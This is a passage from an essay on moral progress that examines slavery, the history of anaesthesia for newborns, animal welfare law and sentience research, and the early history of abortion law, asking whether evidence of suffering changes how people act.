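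The essay *What We Owe the Past* objects that MacAskill dismisses Williams too quickly. It notes that he cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn described his own work as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. But Williams had more than one thesis, and Davis lists Blackburn among the historians who reject the relevant one, about economic decline. The essay is more persuasive about Lay. MacAskill omits that Lay, according to his biographer Marcus Rediker, opposed slavery as part of a wider rejection of marketplace values. Lay's example therefore gives less support than it seems to for separating the moral and economic causes of abolition.

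### The judgment and its enforcement

People might not have concluded that slavery is wrong, or they might have concluded it but failed to make slaveholders stop. The evidence suggests different conclusions about these two possibilities.

The judgment that slavery is wrong does not seem to depend much on historical accident. Aristotle's critics, Gregory of Nyssa and the Germantown settlers reached it in very different societies, and the later ones probably did not get it from the earlier ones, although Gregory and the settlers shared a Bible. Roman jurists conceded that slavery was against nature while they were writing the rules for it. Enslaved people also kept giving evidence against defenders' claims that some people were unfit for freedom. It is hard to imagine a literate society with millions of slaves in which nobody ever condemned slavery, but the condemnation could easily have stayed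 as ineffective as Gregory's, with thoughtful people voicing it and then doing nothing about it.

Enforcement looks much more contingent. Slavery was still profitable in Brazil, Cuba and the American South in 1860. In the twentieth century Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in mines and factories, so industrial economies can use captive labour. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery only in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981, after generations of foreign pressure. It therefore seems plausible, as Brown believes, that slavery in the Americas could also have lasted well into the twentieth century. There is less reason to think it would have lasted for ever. Enslaved people would have kept revolting, and a later conflict between slaveholding powers might have made antislavery useful to one of them, as the American Revolution did.

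Enforcement has probably also affected how many people think slavery is wrong. Children now grow up in countries where it is illegal and nobody they know defends it, so most never have to judge it while profiting from it. Today's near-unanimity is therefore weaker evidence of what people would conclude on their own than the scattered protests of those who condemned slavery when it was legal, profitable and common.

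## Infants: when evidence of pain changed medical practice

The medical treatment of newborns is a better test than the end of slavery of whether new facts about suffering change how people act. Slave owners already knew that the people they whipped felt pain, so such facts had little to do with ending slavery. But for much of the twentieth century, many doctors doubted that newborns could feel pain, and surgeons often operated on them with little or no anaesthetic. Both the belief and the practice changed between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s.

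### Unwanted newborns in Greece and Rome

Babies had gained legal protection long before that, for other reasons. In ancient Greece and Rome, parents who did not want a newborn could leave it outdoors. Some died of cold or hunger, and strangers raised others as their own children or as slaves. Aristotle thought the law should forbid parents to raise a deformed child. Roman families named a baby eight or nine days after birth, and before then the father could decide whether to keep it.

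Some people objected at the time. Jews condemned the killing of newborns, and in the first century the Stoic philosopher Musonius Rufus argued that parents should raise all their children. Christians took up the Jewish view and taught that God had made every child. In 374, about sixty years after Constantine legalised Christianity, the emperor Valentinian made killing an infant a capital crime. But poor parents went on abandoning babies for many centuries.

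Newborns came to count morally even before their families had accepted them, and the law changed because people who had long held this view came to power. Nobody in the dispute had learned anything new about babies. Roman parents could hear an abandoned baby crying and had no theory that it felt nothing. As with slavery, the moral judgment seems to have depended less on chance than its enforcement did.

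### Why doctors withheld anaesthetics

Until the late nineteenth century, people generally thought that babies felt pain more easily than adults. Scientists then came to reject this view. *Infant Pain Denial* (Fernández-Fontecha, 2025) traces the denial of infant pain from 1890 to 1950 through the child study movement, behavioural psychology and paediatrics.

Some doctors inferred that a newborn's nerves were too immature to carry pain because many of the fibres lack a full coat of myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up nerve signals. In the 1940s the psychologist Myrtle McGraw reported that newborns responded to a pinprick by moving their whole bodies instead of pulling away the pricked limb. She concluded that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was not yet involved, so the baby was reacting by reflex and not perceiving pain. *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand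 and Hickey, 1988) lists two further arguments from the medical literature: that babies might not remember pain and so could not interpret it as adults do, and that a high pain threshold would be a useful adaptation for birth.

Doctors also had a practical reason to avoid deep anaesthesia. A premature baby's heart and lungs fail easily, and the older drugs often made them worse. From the 1940s anaesthetists could use curare and similar drugs, which paralyse the muscles but do nothing for pain. They often added only nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. This kept the baby still without the riskier drugs, but it also prevented the crying and struggling that might have made the surgeon doubt the theory.

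It is unclear which reason mattered more. *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, argues that doctors in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive to pain, but Anand and Hickey describe a widespread belief that newborns might not perceive pain. The two reasons supported each other, since doctors who had to withhold a dangerous drug would want to believe that the baby didn't need it.

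It is also unclear how common the practice was. Anand and Hickey call it widespread, particularly for premature babies, although textbooks on paediatric anaesthesia advised against it. In a letter in the Los Angeles Times' *Search for Relief From Pain* (1991), the assistant director of a newborn unit in Long Beach rejected as "totally baseless" a statement that almost all premature babies had until recently undergone surgery without any anaesthetic. The writer could vouch for only one unit, and hospitals probably differed a great deal.

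### The trials

According to the summary of the *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History* (2019), Anand, then a young doctor at Oxford, was measuring how babies' hormones and metabolism responded to surgery, rather than studying pain. He was surprised to find a stress response three times as large as an adult's. This was hard to explain if the babies were adequately anaesthetised.

In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), Anand, Wolfgang Sippell and Albert Aynsley-Green reported on sixteen babies having an operation to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes by itself after birth. All of them received nitrous oxide and a form of curare. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid, at ten micrograms per kilogram. The babies without fentanyl released significantly more adrenaline and other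 stress hormones, and their blood sugar and lactate rose further. On the second and third days after surgery, they were still excreting more of a by-product of muscle breakdown. They also had circulatory and metabolic complications that the fentanyl group did not.

The trial included only sixteen babies, though large effects can show up in a small trial. A more serious limitation is that it measured stress hormones, which adults under general anaesthesia also release when a surgeon cuts them, even though they report no pain afterwards. The trial showed that the babies' bodies reacted strongly to surgery and that an opioid reduced the reaction, but it could not show that the babies were suffering.

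Anand and Paul Hickey, an anaesthetist in Boston, then reviewed the wider evidence in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 1987. They pointed out that adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no insulating myelin. Having less myelin only slows the signals, and they have a shorter distance to travel in a baby. The nerve fibres that carry sensation to the cortex connect to it between 20 and 24 weeks of gestation, well before a full-term birth. A later study than McGraw's found that 124 healthy newborns responded to pinpricks by bending their limbs and grimacing, crying or both.

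Some of their best evidence came from circumcision, which doctors commonly performed without anaesthetic. In one randomised study, 90 per cent of the circumcised babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours afterwards, compared with 16 per cent of the others. A similar study found no such change in babies who had a local anaesthetic. These results also weaken the argument from memory, since the operation was still affecting the babies the next day. That argument was poor in any case, because an adult who knew that a drug would wipe out all memory of an operation would still want an anaesthetic.

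Anand and Hickey wrote that none of their data showed whether newborns experience pain subjectively as older people do. They argued that doctors should still apply "humane considerations" to newborns as forcefully as to anyone else in a similar situation.

In 1992 the two published a larger trial, with 45 newborns having heart surgery. Thirty received deep anaesthesia with high doses of the opioid sufentanil, then a continuous infusion of opiates for 24 hours. The other fifteen received lighter anaesthesia with halothane and morphine, then intermittent doses of morphine and diazepam. Four of the fifteen died after surgery and none of the thirty did. The deeply anaesthetised babies also had fewer cases of sepsis, dangerous acidity in the blood and a severe clotting disorder.

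If the treatment made no difference and four of the 45 babies were going to die anyway, the chance that all four would be in the smaller group is C(15,4)/C(45,4), or about 1 in 109, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But every baby in the trial had some anaesthesia, and halothane weakens the heartbeat, which is a serious drawback in a newborn with a heart defect. Some of the deaths may have been due to halothane rather than to untreated pain.

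### What made doctors change

Parents had meanwhile made the practice public. *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (AVMA, 2001) recounts the case of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who weighed 1 pound 11 ounces. Surgeons closed his ductus arteriosus while he was conscious and paralysed by a muscle relaxant. He died a month later. A doctor had assured his mother, Jill Lawson, that he would have an anaesthetic, but she found out from his medical records that he hadn't. After her account reached *The Washington Post*, other parents came forward with their own stories.

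The newspaper story ran in August 1986, though the American Veterinary Medical Association dates it to 1987. This was before the fentanyl trial appeared in *The Lancet* in January 1987. In September 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that reasonably safe anaesthetics for newborns were available, and that doctors should not withhold them solely because of a baby's age or the supposed immaturity of its cortex. The American Society of Anesthesiologists took the same position that year. Anand and Hickey's review, published two months after the Academy's statement, and the 1992 trial both came too late to have prompted it.

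The fentanyl trial, the publicity and the drugs themselves remain possible causes of the official change. Safer drugs were necessary, because without them doctors who accepted that babies felt pain would still have had to choose between hurting a baby and risking its life. But safer drugs weren't enough. Robinson and Gregory showed in 1981 that anaesthetists could use fentanyl safely in premature babies, yet six years later Anand and Hickey still found minimal anaesthesia widespread. Robinson and Gregory had used the drug before the hormone studies were done. According to Anand and Hickey, the pair justified using it by "philosophic objections" to the alternative and gave no physiological reason.

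Believing that babies feel pain wasn't enough to ensure that doctors treated it. In 1988, *Pain* published *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain*, a survey answered by 60 of the 66 members of the association of paediatric anaesthetists in Britain and Ireland. Most believed that even newborns feel pain, yet they were reluctant to prescribe painkillers. Some may have come to believe it only recently, after the trial and the newspaper stories. But the survey is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which doctors began giving painkillers once they learned that babies feel pain. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* reports that in a follow-up survey about seven years later, every respondent believed newborns feel pain, and practice had changed too.

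Evidence about complications and survival may have done more to change practice in the years between. A doctor who doubted that newborns were conscious, or who thought an hour of forgotten pain was acceptable for the sake of safety, would still want the patient to live. Once anaesthesia looked safer, doctors could use it without first deciding what the baby felt. The Harvard Crimson's *Deep Anaesthesia Safe For Infants*, a brief report on the heart surgery trial, put safety in its headline and noted that earlier drugs for deep anaesthesia had often caused circulation and breathing problems in babies.

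Publicity probably sped up the change. In the oral history, Anand recalled a lukewarm response from his peers until newspapers took up the work. The newspapers accused him and his colleagues of being disgraceful doctors who operated on babies without anaesthesia, and later printed apologies. If Jill Lawson had never asked for her son's records, the professional bodies might have acted some years later, after the review or the deaths in the 1992 trial, though this is a guess. The old practice still seems very unlikely to have survived to the present, because safer opioids were available and doctors were already measuring babies' stress.

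### What a newborn feels

Brain imaging later allowed researchers to look for pain more directly. Goksan, Hartley and colleagues scanned ten newborns and ten adults while poking their feet with a blunt rod that felt to adults like a pencil (*fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, 2015). Twenty brain regions became active in the adults, and 18 of them also became active in the babies. The other two, the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, help adults attach emotion and value to what they feel. The babies' brains also responded to a poke about as strongly as the adults' brains did to one with four times the force.

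In *How do babies feel pain?*, a commentary on the study, Ranger and Grunau (2015) concluded that healthy full-term babies experience some aspects of pain much as adults do. The qualifier "some" matters because a later scanning study, *Functional and diffusion MRI reveal the neurophysiological basis of neonates' noxious-stimulus evoked brain activity*, found only a partial match between newborns' responses and maps of brain activity built from research on adults. The responses matched the maps for "pain" and "nociceptive" (nerve activity set off by potential injury), but not the one for "unpleasant". The babies may still have found the experience unpleasant, because unpleasantness might involve different activity in a baby's brain than in an adult's.

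How much pain a baby feels may also depend on its age. Very premature babies respond to a light tap with much the same burst of brain activity as to a heel prick, and a response specific to pain appears only towards full term, according to Scientific American's *The Mystery of How Babies Experience Pain*. This could mean that the youngest babies feel less. But *History and Overview of Neonatal Pain* reports that the nerve fibres that dampen pain signals on their way to the brain are not complete until about 32 weeks, which is a reason to think they feel more.

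The tests can also give conflicting results for a single baby. In 2010 Rebeccah Slater and colleagues gave newborns either sugar water or plain water before a heel prick. The babies who had sugar grimaced less, but electrodes recorded about as strong a brain response in both groups. A nurse who goes by the baby's expression will think sugar relieves pain. It may do so in a way that the electrodes missed, or it may calm the face without relieving the pain.

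The doubt that doctors voiced in 1950 has shrunk but has not gone away. Even without proof, doctors now treat newborns as feeling pain, because the evidence makes it likely and it would be cruel to wrongly assume they don't.

### An easy case for evidence

Doctors who thought newborns felt nothing still believed that newborns mattered. They were operating to save babies' lives, and killing a baby was a crime. Babies already had moral standing for other reasons, including that they are human and have parents who love them. The new evidence therefore changed what doctors owed a baby during surgery, but not whether they owed it anything. By the standard C. S. Lewis applied to witches, this corrected a factual error and was not a moral advance. The case supports the claim that evidence changes how people treat beings they already care about. It gives much weaker support to the claim that evidence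 leads people to extend moral standing to new beings. Newborns did gain moral standing in the Roman case, but no new evidence was involved.

Acting on the evidence also required little sacrifice. Nobody's income or diet depended on operating on babies without fentanyl. Parents could speak for their babies, and both they and the surgeons wanted the babies to survive, so relieving pain served a goal everyone already had. A harder test would be a case where treating pain put babies in danger.

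Caroline Hartley and colleagues reported a similar test in 2018. They gave premature babies either morphine or a placebo by mouth before a heel prick and an eye examination. They had planned to include 156 babies but stopped after 31, because the morphine was causing breathing problems and did not seem to relieve the pain. The breathing problems showed that the old worry about drugs had some basis.

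Most of the untreated pain now comes from small procedures like these. *Neonate Pain Management* cites a study of 151 newborns who underwent an average of 14 painful procedures a day during their first two weeks. In 2008 Ricardo Carbajal and colleagues reported that staff in intensive care units around Paris had given no specific pain relief for 79 per cent of more than 42,000 painful procedures. The danger of opioids explains only part of this, because breastfeeding a baby or holding it against a parent's skin reduces the signs of pain and carries almost no risk.

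Ignorance of infant pain explains little of its undertreatment. *Pain and pain management in newborn infants* (1997), an American survey, found that doctors and nurses believed such procedures cause babies significant pain and that hospitals undertreated it. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*, which covers Nigerian newborn units, found that every respondent agreed that newborns feel pain, but fewer than 20 per cent of the doctors thought that drawing blood from a vein hurt babies.

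## Animals: why protection spread unevenly

Once safe drugs existed, few people had a reason to ignore a newborn's pain, but far more have a reason to ignore the pain of animals, because people eat them, work them and experiment on them. Most people have believed for centuries that familiar animals can suffer. They have disagreed about how much that suffering counts, and their views have depended heavily on what they used the animal for.

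### Animal machines and Bentham's footnote

René Descartes gave the most famous argument for doubting that animals feel. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he described them as machines made by God, because no animal can hold a conversation or reason through every kind of problem. He may still have thought that they felt something, since he told the philosopher Henry More in 1649 that he did not deny them sensation, so far as it depends on a bodily organ. Some of his followers denied animal pain outright. Nicolas Malebranche wrote that animals cry without pain, and argued that a just God would not let creatures suffer if they had never sinned. In his memoirs, Nicolas Fontaine recalled scholars at the abbey of Port-Royal who beat dogs, compared their yelps to the noise of a spring in a clock, and nailed them to boards to watch their blood circulate.

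Descartes told More that the doctrine cleared people of any suspicion of crime when they killed and ate animals. But it persuaded few people outside learned circles, and dissection provided evidence against it. Voltaire observed in 1764 that anyone who cut open a dog would find the same organs of feeling as in a human, and asked whether nature had put them there so that the dog would feel nothing.

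Jeremy Bentham assumed that animals feel pain and asked why the law ignored it. In a footnote published in 1789, he argued that the law should protect creatures because they can suffer, whether or not they can reason or talk. A grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, so a test based on reason would exclude babies first. Bentham hoped that people would one day see the number of a creature's legs as no better an excuse for tormenting it than the colour of a person's skin. In the same footnote he defended eating meat, arguing that animals do not dread the future and that a butcher can give them a quicker death than nature would. His argument therefore condemned cruelty but not slaughter, and British law has generally made the same distinction.

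### From carthorses to chickens

The Puritans of Massachusetts outlawed cruelty towards animals usually kept for human use in 1641, and the Indian emperor Ashoka had restricted the killing of animals some 1,900 years before that. Defra, the British department for the environment and farming, is therefore wrong to describe an Act of 1822 as the world's first known animal welfare law in its *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025).

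The Act of 1822, which the Irish MP Richard Martin promoted, punished people who cruelly beat horses, donkeys, sheep and cattle. These animals were valuable, and Londoners saw drivers whipping them in the street every day. The Act did not protect dogs or cats. When the Commons debated an earlier version in 1821, one member joked that Martin would be legislating for dogs next, another shouted "And cats!", and the House laughed. Presumably everyone laughing knew that a dog can feel pain. Courts decided that the Act did not cover bulls, so bull-baiting remained legal until 1835, when Parliament banned it and also protected dogs. Hunting foxes with hounds, a sport of the landowning class, stayed legal in England until the Hunting Act of 2004.

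In 1876 an Act of Parliament required scientists to get a licence for painful experiments on live vertebrates, and usually to anaesthetise the animals. The Act stated that the paralysing drug curare did not count as an anaesthetic, so on this point a laboratory dog had firmer legal protection than a premature baby would have in 1985. Scientists needed an extra certificate to experiment on a dog or cat without anaesthetic, or on a horse at all. Pigs did not get this extra protection, though nobody had shown that they felt less than dogs, and the Act did not cover invertebrates.

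Farmers began keeping large numbers of chickens and pigs indoors in the twentieth century. Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* (1964) described the results to British readers and caused an outcry. The government appointed a committee under the zoologist Roger Brambell, which recommended in 1965 that every farm animal should at least have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs. Sixty years later, according to Defra, about 92 per cent of indoor pig production still uses farrowing crates, in which a sow cannot turn round. She is kept there from about five days before she gives birth until her piglets are weaned at around four weeks. The crates stop sows from crushing their piglets, but half of the country's breeding sows give birth outdoors without them.

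People also farm far more animals now than in Martin's time. British farms rear and slaughter around 1.1 billion meat chickens a year, while the country has some 35 million pets. Worldwide, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. Yet 85 per cent of British adults told Defra's researchers that we have a moral duty to safeguard animal welfare. Part of the explanation is economic. Defra notes that a farmer who improves conditions bears the whole cost and may not get a higher price, and that shoppers often can't tell how an animal lived.

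Familiarity also affects which animals people protect. Defra plans to ban snares, which mainly catch foxes but sometimes catch pet dogs, and in a 2025 poll 71 per cent of adults in England wanted them made illegal. The department will also review other wildlife traps, but not the snap traps used for mice and rats at home. There are decent reasons to treat these cases differently, since mice spoil food and a good snap trap kills quickly, but a difference in how much mice and foxes feel isn't one of them.

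### Crabs and octopuses

Few people keep crabs as pets or identify with lobsters, so these animals are a better test of how far evidence can extend protection without affection. In 2021 the British government was preparing a bill to recognise vertebrates as sentient. It asked a team at the London School of Economics, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, to review the evidence of sentience in two groups of invertebrates, cephalopods (including octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (including crabs, lobsters and shrimps).

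Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, assessed more than 300 studies against eight criteria. Three concern anatomy: whether the animal has nociceptors (nerve cells that respond to damage), whether its brain has regions that combine information from different sources, and whether the two are connected. The other five mostly concern behaviour:

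- Anaesthetics or painkillers change how the animal responds to injury.
- It weighs a threat against a possible reward.
- It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
- It learns by association, and doesn't merely become more or less sensitive to a repeated stimulus.
- When injured, it values a painkiller.

Robyn Crook tested the last of these in octopuses. She injected acetic acid into an arm, then gave the animal a local anaesthetic in one chamber. The injured octopuses came to prefer that chamber, while uninjured ones did not. This is hard to explain as a reflex, because the octopus was choosing a place where relief had come earlier. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs were more likely to abandon a poor shell than a good one.

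No single criterion is conclusive, because an animal that feels nothing could easily have nociceptors. Birch and colleagues therefore counted how many criteria each group met with high or very high confidence, and called three "substantial" evidence, five "strong" and seven "very strong". Octopuses met seven, true crabs five, and lobsters and crayfish three. Penaeid shrimps, which include many farmed prawns, met only one, as did nautiluses. The low scores came from a lack of studies, and the researchers were never highly confident that a group failed a criterion.

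They nevertheless recommended protecting every cephalopod and decapod, because the law already protects all vertebrates even though scientists have studied laboratory rats far more closely than most other species. This is sensible, but it means the boundary did not depend on evidence alone. They had to decide how far to generalise from a well-studied crab, and the government had already decided which animals to ask about. British law recognises prawns as sentient but not flies, although Matilda Gibbons and colleagues found in 2022 that adult flies and cockroaches met six of the same eight criteria, one more than true crabs.

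The government quickly accepted the main finding and extended the bill to both groups in November 2021. The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* (2022) defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod and any decapod, and ministers can add other invertebrates. But the government also promised that the change would not directly affect shellfish catching or restaurant kitchens. Its announcement is reproduced on the website of the minister responsible as Zac Goldsmith's *Animal Sentience Recognised in Law* (2021).

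That promise was easy to keep because the Act did not make it an offence to hurt a lobster. It set up the Animal Sentience Committee, which examines whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animal welfare. Ministers have to respond to its reports but don't have to follow them. ShootingUK's *Sentience committee backs deer culling policy* (2026) describes a typical case. The committee found that Defra had paid due regard to welfare in its policies on deer and grey squirrels, but it wanted a review of the shooters' competence.

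Birch and colleagues had asked for much more. They wanted the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes cruelty a crime, to cover both groups, and they wanted a ban on boiling animals alive wherever a more humane method was available. They also wanted to restore a ban on declawing, which means pulling one or both claws off a crab and throwing it back. Britain had banned declawing in 1986 but lost the ban in 2000 because a European regulation overrode it, although there was no new evidence that the practice didn't hurt crabs.

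In January 2026, the Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* reviewed how British laws define an animal. Four of those laws treat captive animals as follows.

| Animal | Sentience Act 2022 | Animal Welfare Act 2006 (cruelty) | Scientific Procedures Act 1986 (experiments) | Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 (who may treat it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
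| Rat | covered | covered | covered | covered |
| Trout | covered | covered | covered | not covered |
| Octopus | covered | not covered | covered | not covered |
| Lobster | covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |

A scientist can therefore perform a painful procedure on a lobster without a licence, an ethical review or any training, but not on an octopus. The committee said such differences had no scientific justification. They are easier to explain historically, since each law reflects Parliament's concerns at the time, and later governments have seldom updated the definitions to match.

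Boiling is a partial exception, because the regulations on killing animals already forbid causing invertebrates "avoidable" pain. The Animal Law Foundation, a charity, argues that live boiling is therefore already illegal, since the pain is avoidable if a quicker method exists. Boiling can take several minutes to kill a crustacean, while a competent person can split a lobster in no more than ten seconds, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026). Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports that the foundation put its argument to Defra and threatened to sue. No court had in fact ruled on the question, but in December 2025 Defra promised guidance stating that live boiling is not an acceptable way to kill decapods.

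The promise of guidance changed little in kitchens. The strategy contained neither a ban nor a timetable, as The Staff Canteen told chefs in *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans*. The shellfish industry's trade association, SAGB (2026), was still waiting to update its advice in January, and the foundation could cite only the government's commitment when it wrote to Welsh ministers that summer. In November 2026, according to Veit's *Open Letter to the UK Government* (2026), 126 academics and professionals asked the government to bring the other laws into line and set up a process for considering new groups such as insects. The same month, New York City lawmakers proposed banning restaurants from boiling live lobsters and crabs, with fines for repeat violations, according to IBTimes UK's *NYC Lawmakers Move To Ban Restaurants From Throwing Live Lobsters and Crabs*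 (2026).

Scientific evidence led to some unpopular animals being added to an official list within about a year, but five years after the review, it had done much less to protect crabs in restaurants.

### Elephants in court

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has tried to bypass legislatures by persuading judges that particular animals are legal persons. It chooses animals whose minds seem most like ours. After losing the chimpanzee case of 2014, it represented Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Happy had passed a test of self-recognition in 2005. Researchers painted a white cross above her eye, and when she looked in a mirror, she repeatedly touched the cross with her trunk. The group petitioned for habeas corpus, the procedure by which courts release people from unlawful detention, and asked that Happy be moved to a sanctuary.

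Happy, an elephant, lost in the New York Court of Appeals by five votes to two (Wills, 2022, *Case Commentary Nonhuman Rights Project Inc. v Breheny 2022*). The majority held that habeas corpus exists to secure "the liberty rights of human beings" (quoted in Tauber, 2022). They did not deny that elephants are intelligent, but were more troubled by what would follow from a ruling for Happy. A lower court had already warned of a "labyrinth of questions". Such a ruling could also have affected farmers, who confine animals such as pigs, and the New York Farm Bureau was among the organisations that submitted arguments to the court.

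In dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson pointed out that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people when the law treated them as property, as in Somerset's case. The majority replied that those people were human. This difference matters because slavery denied people a status they already had, and comparing them with elephants can repeat an old insult. But the majority's reply does not answer Wilson's question of whether a court may use the writ for a being the law does not yet recognise.

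The Colorado Supreme Court (2025) heard the same group's petition for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo, and all six justices who took part rejected it, for narrower reasons. Colorado's statute gives habeas corpus to a "person", and the justices thought the legislature would have been explicit if it had meant to make such a "monumental change in the law" as including animals (Nonprofit Issues, *Animals Lose Again, Denied Standing to Sue for Rights*). New York's judges had more freedom to extend habeas corpus because theirs was a common-law writ that earlier judges had developed, so they had to explain why they wouldn't. Colorado's justices could leave the matter to the legislature. Proof that elephants were much more intelligent would not have changed either court's decision.

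Judges elsewhere have ruled the other way. In 2016 an Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in a zoo in Mendoza, declared her a non-human legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. Chimpanzees are the same in both countries, so the rulings must differ because of the law and the judges. Elephants can also benefit from the law without being legal persons. New British zoo standards, which take effect in 2027, require larger enclosures for them.

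### Non-violence in India

People in India also developed a concern for animals, as we would expect if that concern follows from good reasons. Jains and Buddhists were teaching non-violence towards animals by about the fifth century BC. The *Acaranga Sutra*, an early Jain scripture, gives as a reason that all beings like pleasure and hate pain. The Buddhist *Dhammapada* says that because all fear death, people should compare others with themselves and neither kill nor cause killing. Both arguments resemble the Golden Rule, but they cover other beings as well as humans.

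Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, turned some of this into policy. He announced in his inscriptions that the royal kitchen, which had once killed many thousands of animals a day, now killed only two peacocks and a deer, and would soon stop killing even those. He also provided medical treatment for animals as well as people. A later edict protects parrots, bats, tortoises, squirrels and many other animals, including all four-footed animals that are "neither useful nor edible". It also forbids killing goats, sheep and pigs that are pregnant or nursing, but not other adults of those kinds. Although Ashoka regretted killing, he made the largest concessions where his subjects wanted meat.

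This looks like convergence on the view that animals' pain and fear matter for their own sake. The Indian and European cases aren't fully independent, because Bentham's footnote begins by remarking that Hindus and Muslims had paid some attention to animals' interests. But Bentham could see for himself that horses suffer, and Jain teachings about animals long predate him. The recurrence is good evidence that the idea does not depend on one lucky event.

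The concepts still differ in ways that matter for new cases. Jains traditionally classify living things by the number of senses they have. Plants and tiny beings in water and earth have one, worms have two, and humans and the larger animals have five. Ordinary Jains try not to kill anything with two or more senses, while monks and nuns try to spare the rest as well, and may sweep the ground before them as they walk. This rule covers octopuses without requiring experiments, such as injecting them with acid, to show that they feel pain. Jains also avoid violence partly because they believe it binds the soul of the person who commits it, a reason for restraint that doesn't depend wholly on the victim.

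The difference is clearest with a dying animal. A British vet who puts down a dog in incurable pain acts on the concern that led Bentham to oppose cruelty. Many Jain animal shelters refuse to do this because they regard it as killing, and instead care for the animal until it dies. They would also object to the deer cull that satisfied the Animal Sentience Committee, however skilled the shooters. People in Bentham's tradition mainly ask how much an animal suffers, while Jains mainly ask whether anyone has harmed it. Both would condemn a man for beating a donkey, so someone who saw only such cases might think they had the same concept.

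Early Buddhist monastic rules let monks eat meat if they had not seen, heard or suspected that the animal had been killed for them, while Chinese monasteries later required vegetarian food. Despite its tradition of non-violence, India is now one of the world's largest egg producers and keeps most of its commercial laying hens in battery cages. This should make us less confident in MacAskill's guess that factory farming might not have arisen if India had industrialised first, though India adopted a system that others had already invented.

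### Believing the evidence and carrying on

New evidence can still change minds about crustaceans. Almost 80 per cent of the British public told YouGov that boiling them alive is unacceptable if they feel pain, according to Restaurant Online. Yet *Crabs Are Not Seaside Toys*, from the animal-rights newsletter HERBIVORE CLUB (2026), reports that only 45 per cent of people in an RSPCA survey believed that crustaceans are sentient. Many people therefore seem to accept that causing crustaceans pain would be wrong but doubt that they feel it, as doctors once did with newborns. Persuading these people otherwise might well increase support for a ban on live boiling, particularly since a cook can kill a lobster quickly and still serve it.

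The evidence that pigs, chickens and fish can suffer is already mostly accepted. Abattoirs stun pigs with high concentrations of carbon dioxide, which causes pain and breathlessness before they lose consciousness. Government advisers said in 2003 that the industry should phase this out within five years. Their successors have again called for a ban, and Defra now accepts that commercially feasible alternatives exist and intends to ban the practice, subject to consultation. Fish have waited longer, although nobody in government was arguing that trout feel nothing. Advisers first recommended rules for slaughtering farmed fish in 1996, and there was still no draft law in October 2026, according to *Thirty Years to Decide How Fish Should Die* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026).

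Evidence helped in these cases. Without it, the advisers would have had nothing to recommend, and the Animal Law Foundation could not have argued that boiling causes avoidable pain. But whether pain counts as "avoidable" can depend on how much it would cost to prevent. The Animal Sentience Committee expects human interests, "primarily economic", to influence how far Parliament extends the law. People can accept that evidence of an animal's suffering gives them a reason to change what they do, and still give priority to keeping chicken prices low.

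Reducing the cost of protecting animals may therefore achieve more than another study of their pain. The British egg industry kills 40 to 45 million male chicks a year soon after they hatch, because they cannot lay eggs and they grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Engineers are developing machines that identify an embryo's sex before it hatches. If these become cheap enough, farmers could stop killing day-old chicks without anyone changing their mind about what a chick feels.

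## Fetuses: why the same facts led to opposite laws

People who disagree about abortion usually accept the same embryology, so they have less reason than people who disagree about crabs to hope that another experiment might settle the matter. They can agree that a ten-week fetus is alive, belongs to our species, has a beating heart and cannot yet think. They mostly share a moral concept too, since they all believe that killing an ordinary adult wrongs that adult. Yet some have made ending a ten-week pregnancy a crime by law, and others have made it a legal right. Either one side has made a mistake, or a shared concept and shared facts are not enough to settle the case.

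### Forty days, a hundred and twenty days and quickening

Many older authorities distinguished between earlier and later stages of pregnancy. Aristotle thought a male fetus took form at about 40 days and a female one at about 90. The Greek translation of Exodus that early Christians used sets a fine for causing a miscarriage if the fetus is unformed, and a penalty of a life for a life if it is formed. In the Hebrew text, the penalty depends instead on whether further harm followed, which Jewish commentators took to mean harm to the woman. The translator's choice may have helped Jewish and Christian law diverge.

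Christian canon lawyers later held that the soul arrived at 40 days for males and 80 for females. Many Muslim jurists held that it arrived at 120 days, based on a saying of Muhammad that describes three stages of 40 days before an angel breathes in the spirit. Muslim jurists still disagreed about whether abortion was allowed before then. Many in the Hanafi school permitted it for a good reason, while most in the Maliki school forbade it throughout pregnancy.

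English common law treated abortion differently before and after quickening, when the woman first feels the fetus move, usually at 16 to 18 weeks. According to the history in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 U.S. Supreme Court decision that established a right to abortion, ending a pregnancy before quickening was not an indictable offence. Judges disagreed about how serious an offence it was after quickening. Henry de Bracton called it homicide in the thirteenth century, but Edward Coke later called it "a great misprision, and no murder".

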